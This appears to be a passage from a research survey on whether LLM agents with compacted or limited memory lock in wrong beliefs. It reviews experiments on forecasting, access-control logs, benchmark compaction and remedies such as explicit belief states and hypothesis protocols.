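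The lessons became misleading partly because the model grouped puzzles that only looked alike and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In a simulated household, lessons from tasks that involved moving an object misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. These errors are mostly inventions and losses of detail. Zhang and colleagues did not track whether any one false lesson survived contrary evidence, so the anchoring effect is only indirect evidence of lock-in.

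The decline also appeared in four agents on newer models that could inspect, revise and delete their notes as they liked. All four improved at first and then got worse. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40% without notes to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%, so its notes still helped at the end. GPT-5.5 ended at 68%, ten points below its accuracy without notes.

### Lessons from bad luck

A lesson can be wrong from the start if it is based on a chance outcome. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave eleven models a choice between two tools for a recurring job. A log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. In the latest run, an agent had used the better tool and it had failed. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the log and chose a tool for the next run.

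One more failure changes such a log very little. It lowers the success rate of a tool with 204 successes in 240 runs from 85.0% to 84.6%. Yet the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. They had the same log and knew about the failure in both cases, so the lesson caused the difference.

A chance success with the worse tool had almost no effect on later choices. Models chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The models also differed widely. After a failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

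Some of the switches may have been reasonable. In half of the scenarios, the log included no statement that failures were independent, so a recent failure could have been a sign of a current fault. Most of the effect came from those scenarios. In the other half, the lesson still raised the rate of wrong choices by about four percentage points.

The model invented these lessons, since the log gave no reason to switch tools. Nakayashiki measured only the next choice, so the experiment does not show whether a bad lesson would survive a run of successes with the better tool. The original prompts for lessons asked for different things after a success and after a failure. Using a single prompt for both, which also allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change, reduced the rate of wrong choices from 11.6% to 3.1%.

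### Constraints that nobody checks

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, studied a belief that was sound when the agent's notes recorded it but had since become false. The agent inherited six one-line memories and could look up the source records of two before deciding. According to one memory, a discount had lost customers and the company should not use it again. In the condition of interest, a newer record had withdrawn that finding. An agent that looked up the memory's source would also see the newer record.

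Six models looked up the source of the prohibition in only 20.1% of episodes, and in 23.1% in a repeat of the experiment. Choosing two memories at random would have found it 33% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the prohibition with a neutral remark, the models checked the same memory 66.9% and 72.9% of the time. The models apparently treated a firm prohibition as settled and so checked it less often.

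About three quarters of the decisions followed the outdated constraint. The models followed the newer record in all 69 episodes in which they had looked up the source themselves, so although the pattern looks like lock-in, they were not resisting evidence. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to fetch the right record for them, decisions in line with it rose from 34 to 145 of 150.

The cause was therefore a limit on checking. The models checked the constraint in 5.3% of episodes with one lookup, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. One instruction to check memories that state a limit on one of the options also raised correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. Showing the date of the newest record did not help. The instruction may work less well elsewhere, because here the outdated memory happened to be the one that ruled out the most tempting option. Nakayashiki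 wrote the scenarios, so they do not show how often real agents inherit outdated constraints.

### Lock-in, decision loss or fresh invention

Few of these cases clearly show lock-in.

| Study | Main outcome | Evidence of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Lock-in | Yes, in one run by a small model |
| Cloos and colleagues | A false belief persists in notes | Unclear; the agent may never have tested it |
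| Min and Chen | Fresh invention | At most six of 35 failed runs |
| Chu | Fresh invention, but rarely | None |
| Woolford and Suzuki | Decision loss, often with fresh invention | Five runs, on a claim that compaction had introduced |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fresh invention and lost detail | Indirect; old notes make new ones worse |
| Nakayashiki, on luck | Fresh invention | Not tested |
| Nakayashiki, on constraints | An outdated belief persists | No; models that looked up the newer record followed it |

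The researchers found little lock-in partly because of what they looked for. Min and Chen searched for entries without a source, and Woolford and Suzuki started from a correct decision. Nobody gave an agent a wrong hypothesis, compacted its history, and then showed it clear evidence against that hypothesis.

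## Do agents with less memory revise their beliefs less than agents with the full history?

To test whether having less memory makes agents revise their beliefs less, an experiment has to vary an agent's memory, keep the task the same and track the agent's beliefs. Several experiments vary memory on a fixed task, but nearly all of them score only the final answer. Agents with less memory do worse in some of these experiments, and as well or slightly better in others. Only a few results show anything about how the agents revised their beliefs.

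Task success is a poor measure of belief revision. Suppose an agent's first hypothesis is right in 80% of tasks. If it never revises that hypothesis, it succeeds in 80% of tasks. A second agent starts with equally accurate hypotheses but revises them in response to contrary results. It replaces 80% of its wrong hypotheses with the right one, but misleading results also make it drop 30% of its right ones. It succeeds in only 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 80% = 72% of tasks.

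### A forecaster that keeps only its latest belief

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) presents an agent called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which searches the web and looks up data to estimate the probability of future events. At each step it writes a belief state containing a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. Murphy compared two versions, both running on Gemini 3.1 Pro with at most ten model calls per forecast. One received its full history, including all its earlier belief states, while the other received only its instructions, its latest belief state, and its latest action and result.

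Murphy scored the forecasts with the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average of (forecast − outcome)²))

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that always answers 50% scores 50.

The test used 100 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half about published data, such as whether a share price would rise. Each version attempted every question twice, and Murphy averaged the two forecasts. On the 92 questions where every run produced a forecast, the limited version scored 75.12 and the full-history version scored 72.72. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 25 and 27 percentage points.

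The difference of 2.40 points has a 95% interval from −0.17 to 4.36, so it could be due to chance. If limited memory does make the forecasts worse, the interval suggests the effect is very small. The full-history version failed to submit a forecast in nine of its 200 runs, compared with one for the limited version. Murphy excluded the affected questions for both versions, so the scores do not reflect these failures.

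This comparison doesn't measure bias. Murphy scored only the final forecasts, and each agent chose its own searches, so the two versions did not receive the same evidence. Both versions could also see their own latest probability, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of seeing an earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues isolated the second effect by hiding the earlier answer.

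A final score can leave out much of how an agent's estimate changed, as one run with the full-history design shows. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The agent's estimate fell to 5% after its first search. It rose to 65% when the agent learned that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and it stayed there for seven steps. The agent then gave more weight to signs it had already seen that the site used fixed map images, which take a long time to update, and submitted 28%. The name did not appear. The seven steps at 65% might be lock-in or reasonable persistence while the searches were inconclusive.

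An update rule can also be free of order effects and still forecast badly. Murphy replayed saved evidence from 80 questions through several rules. In the simplest, a model rated how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. The program turned each pair of ratings into a weight of evidence and added the weights to the starting log odds. This rule passes the order check because the weights add up to the same total in any order. It scored 63.1, almost exactly the same as the starting estimates alone, while the agent's own belief updates scored 70.4. The model's ratings contained too little information to improve the forecasts.

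Writing down beliefs seems to matter more than deleting the history, at least for some models. When Murphy added the belief state to an agent that kept its full history, the score rose by 3.00 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.99 with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4 it fell by 0.42, which could be due to chance. Testing a fourth version, with limited memory and no belief state, would show how much the limited-memory agent depends on its belief state.

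### A few relevant findings instead of all of them

Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs directly in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. They used AutoDiscovery, a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them by running code. Before and after each test, a model rates how likely the hypothesis is, from 0 to 1. They counted a result as surprising if the belief moved by at least 0.3.

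A model that remembers earlier findings should be surprised less often. Suppose that without memory, its belief in a hypothesis rises from 0.5 before a test to 0.9 after it, which counts as a surprise. If earlier findings had already raised its starting belief to 0.75, the same result would no longer count as a surprise.

Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini three kinds of memory across five research topics, with 200 hypotheses in each run:

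| Memory of earlier findings | Average number of surprises |
|---|---|
| None | 85.1 |
| Full history | 56.9 |
| The 25 most similar findings | 53.3 |
| Facts extracted and merged by the memory system Mem0 | 61.6 |

The model predicted results slightly better with 25 relevant findings than with all of them. In a longer test with 800 hypotheses, the full history resulted in about 23 more surprises than the 25 retrieved findings and used more than eight times as many tokens. Retrieving one finding or 50 also resulted in more surprises than retrieving 25. Mem0 differs from the other two memory setups in form as well as size, so its weaker result may come from how it rewrites findings.

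These results show how well a model applies old evidence to a new question. Because the model sees each hypothesis for the first time, they don't show whether it gives up one it has already adopted. Old evidence also sometimes misled the model. Retrieval removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number.

### Errors that persist because the evidence is gone

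*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tested a stricter limit. After every step, the agent rewrites its beliefs in ordinary language, using only its previous beliefs, its last action and the result. It then chooses its next action based on the new beliefs alone. The study compared this agent with one that sees its full history and one that sees both its history and its beliefs. It used three models and five tasks, including the word game Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind and diagnosing a customer's problem.

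Agents that saw only their beliefs generally did worse than agents that saw the full history. Their success fell by up to 58% with DeepSeek R1, 50% with DeepSeek V3 and 17% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where this gap was large, agents that saw both the history and their beliefs usually did better than those that saw only their beliefs, so the loss came mostly from removing the history rather than from having to write down beliefs.

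Gemini's loss may have been smaller because its belief states were longer. By step 20 they averaged 52% of the length of the full history, compared with 27% for R1 and 21% for V3. In two of the tasks, Gemini copied out every answer it had received and its summary became longer than the full history, so its memory was hardly limited there.

Lidayan and colleagues read the belief states to see what had gone wrong. Some contained reasoning errors, such as the false conclusion that a secret code could not repeat a digit, and others contained invented memories of earlier turns. Agents copied these errors into later belief states. They corrected themselves when a new observation contradicted the error, but by then they had often wasted too many turns to succeed.

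This result is the clearest sign in these experiments that less memory can slow belief revision. An agent with its full history can check a doubtful belief against all the earlier feedback and may find the contradiction at once. An agent with only its beliefs has to wait for new evidence, but it accepts that evidence when it comes. By contrast, Wilson's model predicts that a learner with few memory states will ignore most contrary signals while it is in an extreme state.

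Much of the loss seems to come from poor notes rather than a shortage of space. When Lidayan and colleagues trained a model with rewards for the information in its belief states, the gap to full-history agents in a shared coding task shrank from 21% to 8%. In a number-guessing game the gap disappeared, even though the trained model's belief states used less memory.

### Long logs that models cannot follow

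In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, Guo and Guo (2026) gave models a log of decisions about which computer services may write to which databases. In the log, offices grant, withdraw and reinstate access. Grants can expire, and a junior office cannot overrule a senior one. After reading the log, the models had to determine whether a given service could write to a given database at that moment.

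The logs come in pairs that share nearly all their text but have opposite answers. In one pair, the first log contains a grant, a withdrawal and then a reinstatement, and the second has the reinstatement before the withdrawal. Guo and Guo measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on cases it should approve and its accuracy on cases it should refuse. Guessing, or always giving the same answer, scores 50%.

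Researchers compared giving a model the whole log with giving it an explicit state, which is a short list of the permissions currently in force. To build that list, a model converts each log line into a standard form, and an ordinary program then applies the access rules.

| Reader | Log, 256 events | State, 256 events | Log, 1,024 events | State, 1,024 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49% | 80% | not tested | not tested |
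| Qwen2.5-72B | 72% | 94% | 55% | 92% |
| QwQ-32B | 85% | 98% | 52% | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 99% | 87% | 99% |

Small models lost accuracy early. Qwen2.5-14B was right 83% of the time after eight events but did no better than chance after 256. The strongest reader, gpt-oss-120b, stayed accurate on much longer logs. Guo and Guo had decided in advance that the explicit state needed a lead of at least ten percentage points for the difference to be meaningful. With gpt-oss-120b, its lead was 4 points at 256 events, 7 at 512 and 12 at 1,024. A second run at 1,024 events gave 9 points, and the two runs together gave 10, so even at that length the lead only just meets the threshold.

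All the models in this table are much weaker than the strongest current ones, which may stay accurate over even longer logs. The method of comparison still applies to those stronger models. An agent with a short memory may do better than one with its full history simply because the second cannot locate the information it needs in the text.

### Withdrawals that outlast reinstatements

When given the whole log, the smaller models tended to act on bans and miss their reversal. Guo and Guo used logs of 64 events to test 19 cases in which a service had lost access and then regained it. Qwen2.5-14B wrongly refused 11 of them, and the 7B version refused 15. An alarming notice about a different service was enough to make the 7B model refuse one that had valid access.

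A general drift towards refusal explains these results better than lock-in on the withdrawal does. As logs grew from 8 to 256 events, the share of refusals rose from 41% to 65% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 43% to 94% for phi-4, although approval was the right decision in half of the cases at every log length.

The paired logs can also be used to check whether models rely too much on first impressions. When a log began with a grant and ended with a withdrawal, a model that relied on the first event would approve. The 7B model correctly refused in 86 to 93% of such cases. When a senior office withdrew access and a junior office later granted it, the withdrawal should have stood, but the same model refused only 57% of the time, often following the later event instead. Across the three models they examined for this, Guo and Guo also found no consistent link between accuracy and how far the deciding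 event was from the end of the log.

### A ledger with room to spare

Guo and Guo also had Qwen2.5-14B keep its own ledger, a list of who currently had access. Every 16 events, the model received its old ledger and the new events, then wrote a new ledger within a token limit. Its input did not indicate which service the final question would be about. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same model reading either the full log or the correct list of current access, cut to fit the token limit. Each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

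| What the model reads | Token limit | 32 events | 64 events | 256 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | none | 83% | 65% | 49% |
| Its own ledger | 128 | 68% | 55% | 51% |
| Its own ledger | 256 | 66% | 67% | 50% |
| Correct state | 128 | 94% | 64% | 53% |
| Correct state | 256 | 94% | 85% | 60% |
| Correct state | 512 | 94% | 90% | 79% |

After 32 events, scores were 15 to 17 points lower with the ledger than with the full log. The token limit cannot explain this gap, because the model scored 94% when it read a correct state within the same limit. After 256 events, scores were at chance with both the ledger and the full log, so the comparison at that length does not measure the effect of memory.

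After 256 events, a readable version of the state takes about 500 tokens, so it could not fit in a 256-token ledger. But the model's final ledgers averaged just 171 tokens, and only 8 of 80 mentioned the service and database in the question. Guo and Guo found that the model deleted entries it treated as inactive, and these never reappeared.

The failure happened while the model was rewriting its record. The same model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 log lines correctly when shown one line at a time. After 256 events, it answered 80% of questions correctly when a program used these interpretations to update the state, but 59% when the model made the updates from the same interpretations.

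Dropping an entry is closer to decision loss than to lock-in, because the agent can't keep relying on an old permission that is no longer in its notes. The task also differs from Hellman and Cover's, as Guo and Guo point out. Every log entry is reliable, and a single entry can settle the answer, so the model never has to build up confidence from many weak signals. Guo and Guo calculate that the whole state fits in 110 to 281 bits, or 7 to 17 tokens in the most compact code, which is far below every limit they tested.

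### When the agent's progress is saved elsewhere

Scores on some benchmarks barely change when agents compact their history, but this is little evidence of whether the agents remember well. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on three kinds of long task: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding existing programs and training small language models. They kept the harness the same and forced compaction at limits between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest limit, the GPT models compacted their history 15 to 28 times per run on average. At the highest, Claude Opus 4.6 and the GPT models compacted theirs at most twice on average.

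Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed with the token limit. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse when it compacted often, scoring 38% on reproducing papers at the lowest limit and about 60% at limits of 260,000 tokens and above. There were only three papers, with two runs of each, and the results for training language models varied too much to support a conclusion.

Salle and colleagues argue that these tasks protect agents from the effects of forgetting because the goal stays fixed, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work remains on disk. An agent that forgets how it wrote a function can open the file. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen and colleagues measured how much the saved work helps. They interrupted coding runs at three points and had an agent take over with no record of the earlier conversation and only as many actions as the interrupted run had left. The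 agent started from either the original code or the half-finished code. They compared these runs with ones in which the agent received both the half-finished code and a summary.

| Point of interruption | Original code, no summary | Half-finished code, no summary | Half-finished code and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

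At the first point, the saved code alone was as useful as the code and a summary together. Later the summary helped, probably because it included information missing from the code, such as approaches the agent had tried and rejected. Web-search tasks showed the opposite trend, with accuracy after compaction falling from 52.9% at the first point to 34.6% at the last, because an agent that gathers information has nearly all its progress in the history.

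The files a debugging agent edits show what it changed, but they don't preserve its hypothesis, just as they don't preserve its progress in a search. If the agent blamed the cache for a bug, for example, the files don't show why, or which result counted against that explanation. A benchmark that only checks whether the code works can therefore miss that the agent has lost much of its evidence about the bug's cause.

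Rules that appear only in the conversation are also easily lost when it is summarized. In the program-rebuilding task, the prompt contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three, and the tenth left out about two. In real sessions between programmers and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Bans survived in Guo and Guo's full logs but often disappeared from these summaries, so an agent's memory design may affect which errors it makes more than any fixed tendency of the model does.

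Neither benchmark was designed to detect lock-in. Chen and colleagues used only tasks that the agent reliably solved, which excludes tasks where it usually gets stuck on a wrong idea. Their test could therefore show compaction spoiling good reasoning, but had little chance of showing it free an agent from a wrong idea. They found that summaries could turn tentative evidence into settled conclusions, and that agents were then more likely to stop early, before seeing the contrary evidence needed to test for lock-in.

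One comparison by Salle and colleagues gives indirect evidence on whether an agent's own earlier words keep it committed to a bad plan. They deleted the agent's earlier reasoning before a model wrote the summary. If that reasoning had kept agents committed to bad plans, deleting it should have improved their scores. No score improved reliably, and GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers fell from 59% to 43%. But the summariser still had the agent's visible messages and actions, and nobody had checked whether the agents' early plans were wrong.

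### Changing the order as well as the memory

The closest experiment to a direct test is a smaller one by Guo and Guo. They wrote logs of 128 events in which one service repeatedly lost and regained access, and made pairs by swapping the last two decisions about that service. They then varied how much of each log two Qwen models could see. The models were wrong 2 to 6% of the time when they saw only the last two decisions about the service, 18 to 31% when they saw the last four, and 42 to 50% when they saw the whole log.

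For the same events, the models followed the latest one better when they had less memory. But the short views contained only lines about the right service, so they left out distractions as well as old evidence. The order check does not apply, because each decision cancelled the one before and the order therefore carried information. The result measures how well the models tracked a change, so it does not show whether they gave early evidence too much weight.

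None of the experiments in this section varies an agent's note budget or number of memory states while presenting the same uncertain evidence in different orders. They therefore do not test the central prediction from Wilson's model, that lock-in grows as notes record fewer levels of confidence.

An experimenter could run such a test on Murphy's forecaster with few changes, because Murphy already replays saved search results to compare update rules. The experimenter could feed the same results, in their original order and in reverse, to the full-history version and the limited one. All the documents date from before the forecast, so their reading order should hardly matter. If reversing the order changed the limited agent's final probability more than the full-history agent's, the direction of the changes would show whether the limited agent gave the extra weight to the early or the late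 results.

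## What reduces lock-in, and what does it cost?

An agent may keep a wrong hypothesis because it never checks it, because its notes no longer mention the alternatives, or because it never works out what a result implies. These causes need different remedies. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) distinguishes obtaining evidence from using it to update a belief. Prompting an agent to run tests that could falsify its hypothesis, as Jhaveri and colleagues do, mainly helps it obtain evidence. Min and Chen prune unsupported summary entries, while Woolford and Suzuki compact by fixed rules and keep a searchable history. Both methods protect the record the agent works from.

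Any remedy that makes beliefs easier to overturn may also lead agents to abandon sound ones, so it needs testing against both errors.

### Checking every change to a belief

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Progression of States, a harness that replaces the agent's history with an explicit belief state. The belief state lists the things that matter to the task, their current condition and how they are related, with a confidence level and source for each condition and relation. It also lists what the agent still has to find out and do. The agent picks one of these items and works on it until it is done.

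After each action, the agent drafts an update. The Belief Sentinel, a second call to the same model, checks new and changed entries against each other and against the evidence. It should notice, for example, if the draft records a microwave as both open and closed. The agent considers the objections and revises the draft before saving it. Because the same model does both jobs, the Sentinel may repeat the agent's misreading.

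An agent with consistent beliefs can still get stuck, so the harness also calculates a health score from the last eight updates:

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of gaps that stayed open throughout, S is the share of updates that brought no progress, and R measures how often the agent's picture of the situation returned to an earlier one. A score of 0.25 or less means the agent is stuck. Suppose four questions stay open, seven of eight updates bring no progress, and R is low. The score is 1 − 1 × 0.875 = 0.125, so the harness intervenes. If the agent had answered one of the four questions, the score would be 0.34 and the harness would not intervene.

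When the harness intervenes, it tells the agent to stop repeating an ineffective action, break out of a loop or return to the open question. If the agent lacks information, it must also look for evidence that distinguishes between the remaining explanations. In one run, an agent could not tell whether slow requests came from a database or processing inside the inventory service. The harness flagged the problem at step 22. After three more unproductive actions, the agent checked processor activity, revised its belief and submitted the right diagnosis at step 27.

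This mechanism detects stalled work, which only partly overlaps with lock-in. In diagnosis tasks it counts any large change in confidence as progress, so it can't distinguish an agent that suddenly becomes surer of a wrong explanation from one that corrects itself. Once an agent has wrongly closed a question, no gap remains to trigger the alarm.

Luo and colleagues tested the harness on 103 software incidents, asking the agent to name both the faulty component and the type of fault in each. They also ran ablations (reruns with one part removed).

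| Version | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 24.3% | 36.9% | 32.0% |
| Progression of States | 38.8% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Without validation of updates | 31.1% | 48.5% | 47.6% |
| Without detection and recovery | 34.0% | 46.6% | 42.7% |

Without validation, the agent correctly diagnosed eight fewer incidents with Qwen3.7-Plus, but only three and two fewer with the other models, and those smaller differences could be chance. Without detection and recovery, it correctly diagnosed five to seven fewer. Much of the gain remains when either part is removed, so the written belief state may account for a good deal of it, although no ablation tested the belief state alone. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the whole gain came from naming the type of fault, since the agent found the faulty component in 68.0% of incidents, compared with 68.9% with the full history.

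On medical cases, removing validation lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Many of the wrong diagnoses came from agents that had correct information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it.

With Qwen3.7-Plus, the harness used 1.8 million tokens per incident, about five times as many as the full-history agent. Building and checking beliefs accounted for 84% of the harness's tokens. Luo and colleagues scored only final answers, so we don't know how often an objection from the Sentinel made an agent drop a correct belief.

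### Keeping the alternatives in memory

If a summary mentions only the leading explanation, the agent has no alternative to switch to when that explanation fails. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the alternatives in a fixed-size memory. At each step the model receives 12 vectors, lists of numbers that take the place of words in its input. Four carry the evidence common to all hypotheses, and the other eight carry one weighted hypothesis each.

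Each hypothesis assigns a probability to the result of the agent's latest action. To score a hypothesis, LAMB takes the natural logarithm of that probability and subtracts the average logarithm across all hypotheses. If two hypotheses gave the result probabilities of 80% and 20%, their scores are +0.69 and −0.69, which differ by the logarithm of their likelihood ratio (4). A trained network uses these scores to revise the hypotheses and then recalculates their weights. The procedure resembles Bayes' rule but is not guaranteed to give the same answer.

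Ding and colleagues trained LAMB with the small model Qwen3-8B and tested it on 200 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. It completed 95.5% of them within 50 actions, and 90.5% when they retrained it without the separate hypotheses, so the hypotheses added about ten completed tasks. Replacing the whole structure with 12 unstructured vectors cut success to 51.5%. This drop is little evidence for the value of separate hypotheses, because the unstructured vectors themselves lowered performance. The model completed 82.0% of the tasks with no memory vectors at all.

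The closest measure to lock-in is how often an agent retried a failed action without fixing the cause. LAMB's agent never did this, while such retries made up 20.1% of the actions of an agent using PABU, a text-based belief memory. These retries are not clear evidence of lock-in, because missing notes can also cause them.

Ding and colleagues also checked whether the memory loses evidence. After eight further steps, a simple classifier given the shared part of the memory picked out an earlier observation from four candidates 98.4% of the time. They did not test whether one misleading result could displace a correct hypothesis.

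LAMB uses about 4,000 input tokens per household task. The untrained model with its full history used 297,000, partly because it took three times as many steps. Training LAMB is harder than running it, because training requires examples of expert actions and a simulator that reveals the true hidden state, which a programmer debugging real software doesn't have. People also can't read the vectors directly to find a mistaken belief.

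An agent that keeps several hypotheses can still fail. Ding and colleagues tested BeliefMem, another group's system that stores candidate conclusions with probabilities. It completed 6.0% of the household tasks within 30 actions, compared with 92.5% for LAMB and 24.0% for the untrained model with its full history. BeliefMem may have scored so low because it was poorly suited to this setup.

### Connecting results to hypotheses

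In Gogleva and colleagues' organism task, agents usually obtained decisive evidence but then failed to use it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a Hypothesis Evolution Protocol that requires the agent to record how each result affects its hypotheses. The agent registers each hypothesis with a starting probability and a testable prediction. It then links each result to a hypothesis, marks the result as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and states a new probability. For computed results, the software accepts the new probability only if the agent certifies that the test was sound.

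The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only at 80% or above and refuted only at 20% or below. It can also shelve a hypothesis if it gives a reason. The log is permanent, so a later rewrite cannot erase a decision.

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared three runs under the protocol with three runs of a planning agent on the same question about crystal structures. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. Under the protocol, a belief update followed 78% of the steps that recorded evidence. Part of this difference comes from the measure, because the protocol provides a tool for updating beliefs and each successful use counts as an update. The comparison doesn't show that the protocol led to better answers.

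Agents abandoned some hypotheses. The probability assigned to one explanation for how atoms are arranged in a family of crystals fell from 50% to 14%, and the probability of a refined version fell from 58% to 18%. But every hypothesis that started above 70% ended up supported. As Takahara and Mizoguchi point out, either those hypotheses deserved their high starting probabilities or the agent did not test them severely enough.

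Certification also allows lock-in, because an agent can decline to certify evidence against its belief. In Ríos-García and colleagues' study, an agent blamed a mismatched spectrum on its simulator. Under certification, it could have declined to certify that result and kept its belief. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having a program or an independent agent judge the evidence, rather than the agent itself.

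The thresholds offer some protection against the opposite failure, because evidence must favour a hypothesis's rival by 36 to 1 to justify lowering the hypothesis from 90% to 20%. But the protocol depends on a capable model. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved, and in one run GPT-4.1 did computations but never attached a result to any of its three hypotheses.

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has the agent write its hypotheses as causal models, each with a diagram of what affects what and a set of equations. The agent keeps several models at once. It chooses the experiment for which their predictions differ most, records those predictions, and then runs it. It edits the models that predicted badly, retests the edited versions on all earlier results, and discards any that contradict them.

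In one task, an agent had to determine whether gene B activates or suppresses gene C. The first four results favoured activation, which was wrong. The agent then looked for conditions where the two models' predictions differed. In one such experiment, the activation model predicted a reading of 24.6 and the suppression model 78.3, and the actual reading was 115.3. After 16 observations, the agent switched to suppression. The equations gave it a prediction from each hypothesis, which the agents in the organism task lacked.

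Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. The table shows how well agents running on GPT-5.5 explained those laws.

| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 51.6% |
| EvoSCM, six causal models | 75.1% |
| One causal model | 63.3% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% |
| Hypotheses in ordinary text | 48.2% |
| No predictions recorded in advance | 63.5% |
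| No check of revised models | 67.1% |

The last row shows the opposite failure. Without the check, an agent can accept a revision that explains the newest result but contradicts older ones, and its score drops by eight points. When hypotheses were written in ordinary text, the rest of the procedure did no better than an ordinary agent. This is discouraging for most debugging, where people rarely write hypotheses as equations.

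EvoSCM used more tokens than the ordinary agent on the physics tasks and fewer on the gene networks. All the tests used simulations, and in the gene example the correct mechanism was among the candidates from the start.

### Weighting evidence by its source

Another approach is to let reliable reports change a belief more than unreliable ones. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. Each report has a reliability r. If there are two possible values, a report multiplies the odds of the value it names by r/(1 − r), which is 9 when r is 0.9 and 1 (no change) when r is 0.5.

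This update did not help on 385 questions about long conversations. A model acting as judge accepted 69.6% of the answers with the update, and 72.5% when the memory simply kept the latest value. The system assigned every report the same reliability, and the conversations rarely contained contradictions to resolve.

Singh then wrote 60 short scenarios with conflicting statements and had a model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, so that "confirmed" counted for more than "I think". In scenarios where confident statements tended to be true, the memory scored 100%, compared with 90% for a model that read all the statements and 67% for keeping the latest value. In scenarios where the false statements were the confident ones, the memory scored zero, while keeping the latest value scored 42%.

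Singh capped each report's reliability according to its source, because anyone can write confidently. With the cap, fifty false reports from a source rated 0.2 did not overturn a belief based on four trusted reports. But the cap also reduced accuracy from 100% to 54% when true corrections came from a source rated 0.3.

The formula helps explain both results. At r = 0.2 the factor is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so when there are two possible values, a report from a distrusted source counts as evidence against the value it gives. If the factor could never fall below 1, such reports would have no effect, but the agent still could not learn from a true correction from that source.

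Source weighting can increase lock-in if the first belief came from a trusted source and the correction did not. It might reduce lock-in if the agent gave its own interpretations no weight as new evidence. The same change would prevent lock-in in Fryer and colleagues' model, but Singh did not test this use.

### How often to reopen a settled question

On a long task, Wilson's best learner rarely leaves an extreme state, but it does still leave occasionally. An agent could imitate this by reviewing its settled beliefs from time to time. Suppose that a review takes five steps and always finds the truth, and that the agent wastes every step it takes before correcting a wrong belief. If a belief has a 10% chance of being wrong, a review saves a tenth of the remaining steps on average, so it is worthwhile when more than 50 steps remain. If the chance is 1%, it is worthwhile only when more than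 500 steps remain.

A belief can also become wrong later, for instance when the agent edits the program or garbles its notes. Say this happens once in 1,000 steps on average. With a review every n steps, an error lasts about n/2 steps before the agent finds it, so the loss per step of work is roughly

5/n + n/2,000

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, at n = √(2 × 5 × 1,000) = 100.

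| Steps between reviews | Lost to reviews, per 100 steps | Lost to errors, per 100 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

At the best interval, about nine in ten reviews find no errors. Because that interval grows with the square root of the average time between errors, reviews should become only ten times rarer if errors become a hundred times rarer, much as in Wilson's rule for longer tasks.

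Real reviews are sometimes wrong. If a review overturns a correct belief 5% of the time, and the agent then needs 100 steps to recover, each review adds about five steps on average. The best interval between reviews rises to about 140 steps, and the total loss rises to 14 steps per 100. A single review halfway through a task would then save steps only if the task were longer than about 200 steps, compared with about 140 if reviews were perfect.

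Progression of States audits the whole belief state every 8 steps on three benchmarks and every 32 on the fourth. If an audit takes as much work as one step, auditing every 8 steps is best when a belief goes wrong every 32 steps, and auditing every 32 is best when one goes wrong every 512. Luo and colleagues removed the audits and the checks on individual updates together in their ablation, so it doesn't show whether either interval is a good choice.

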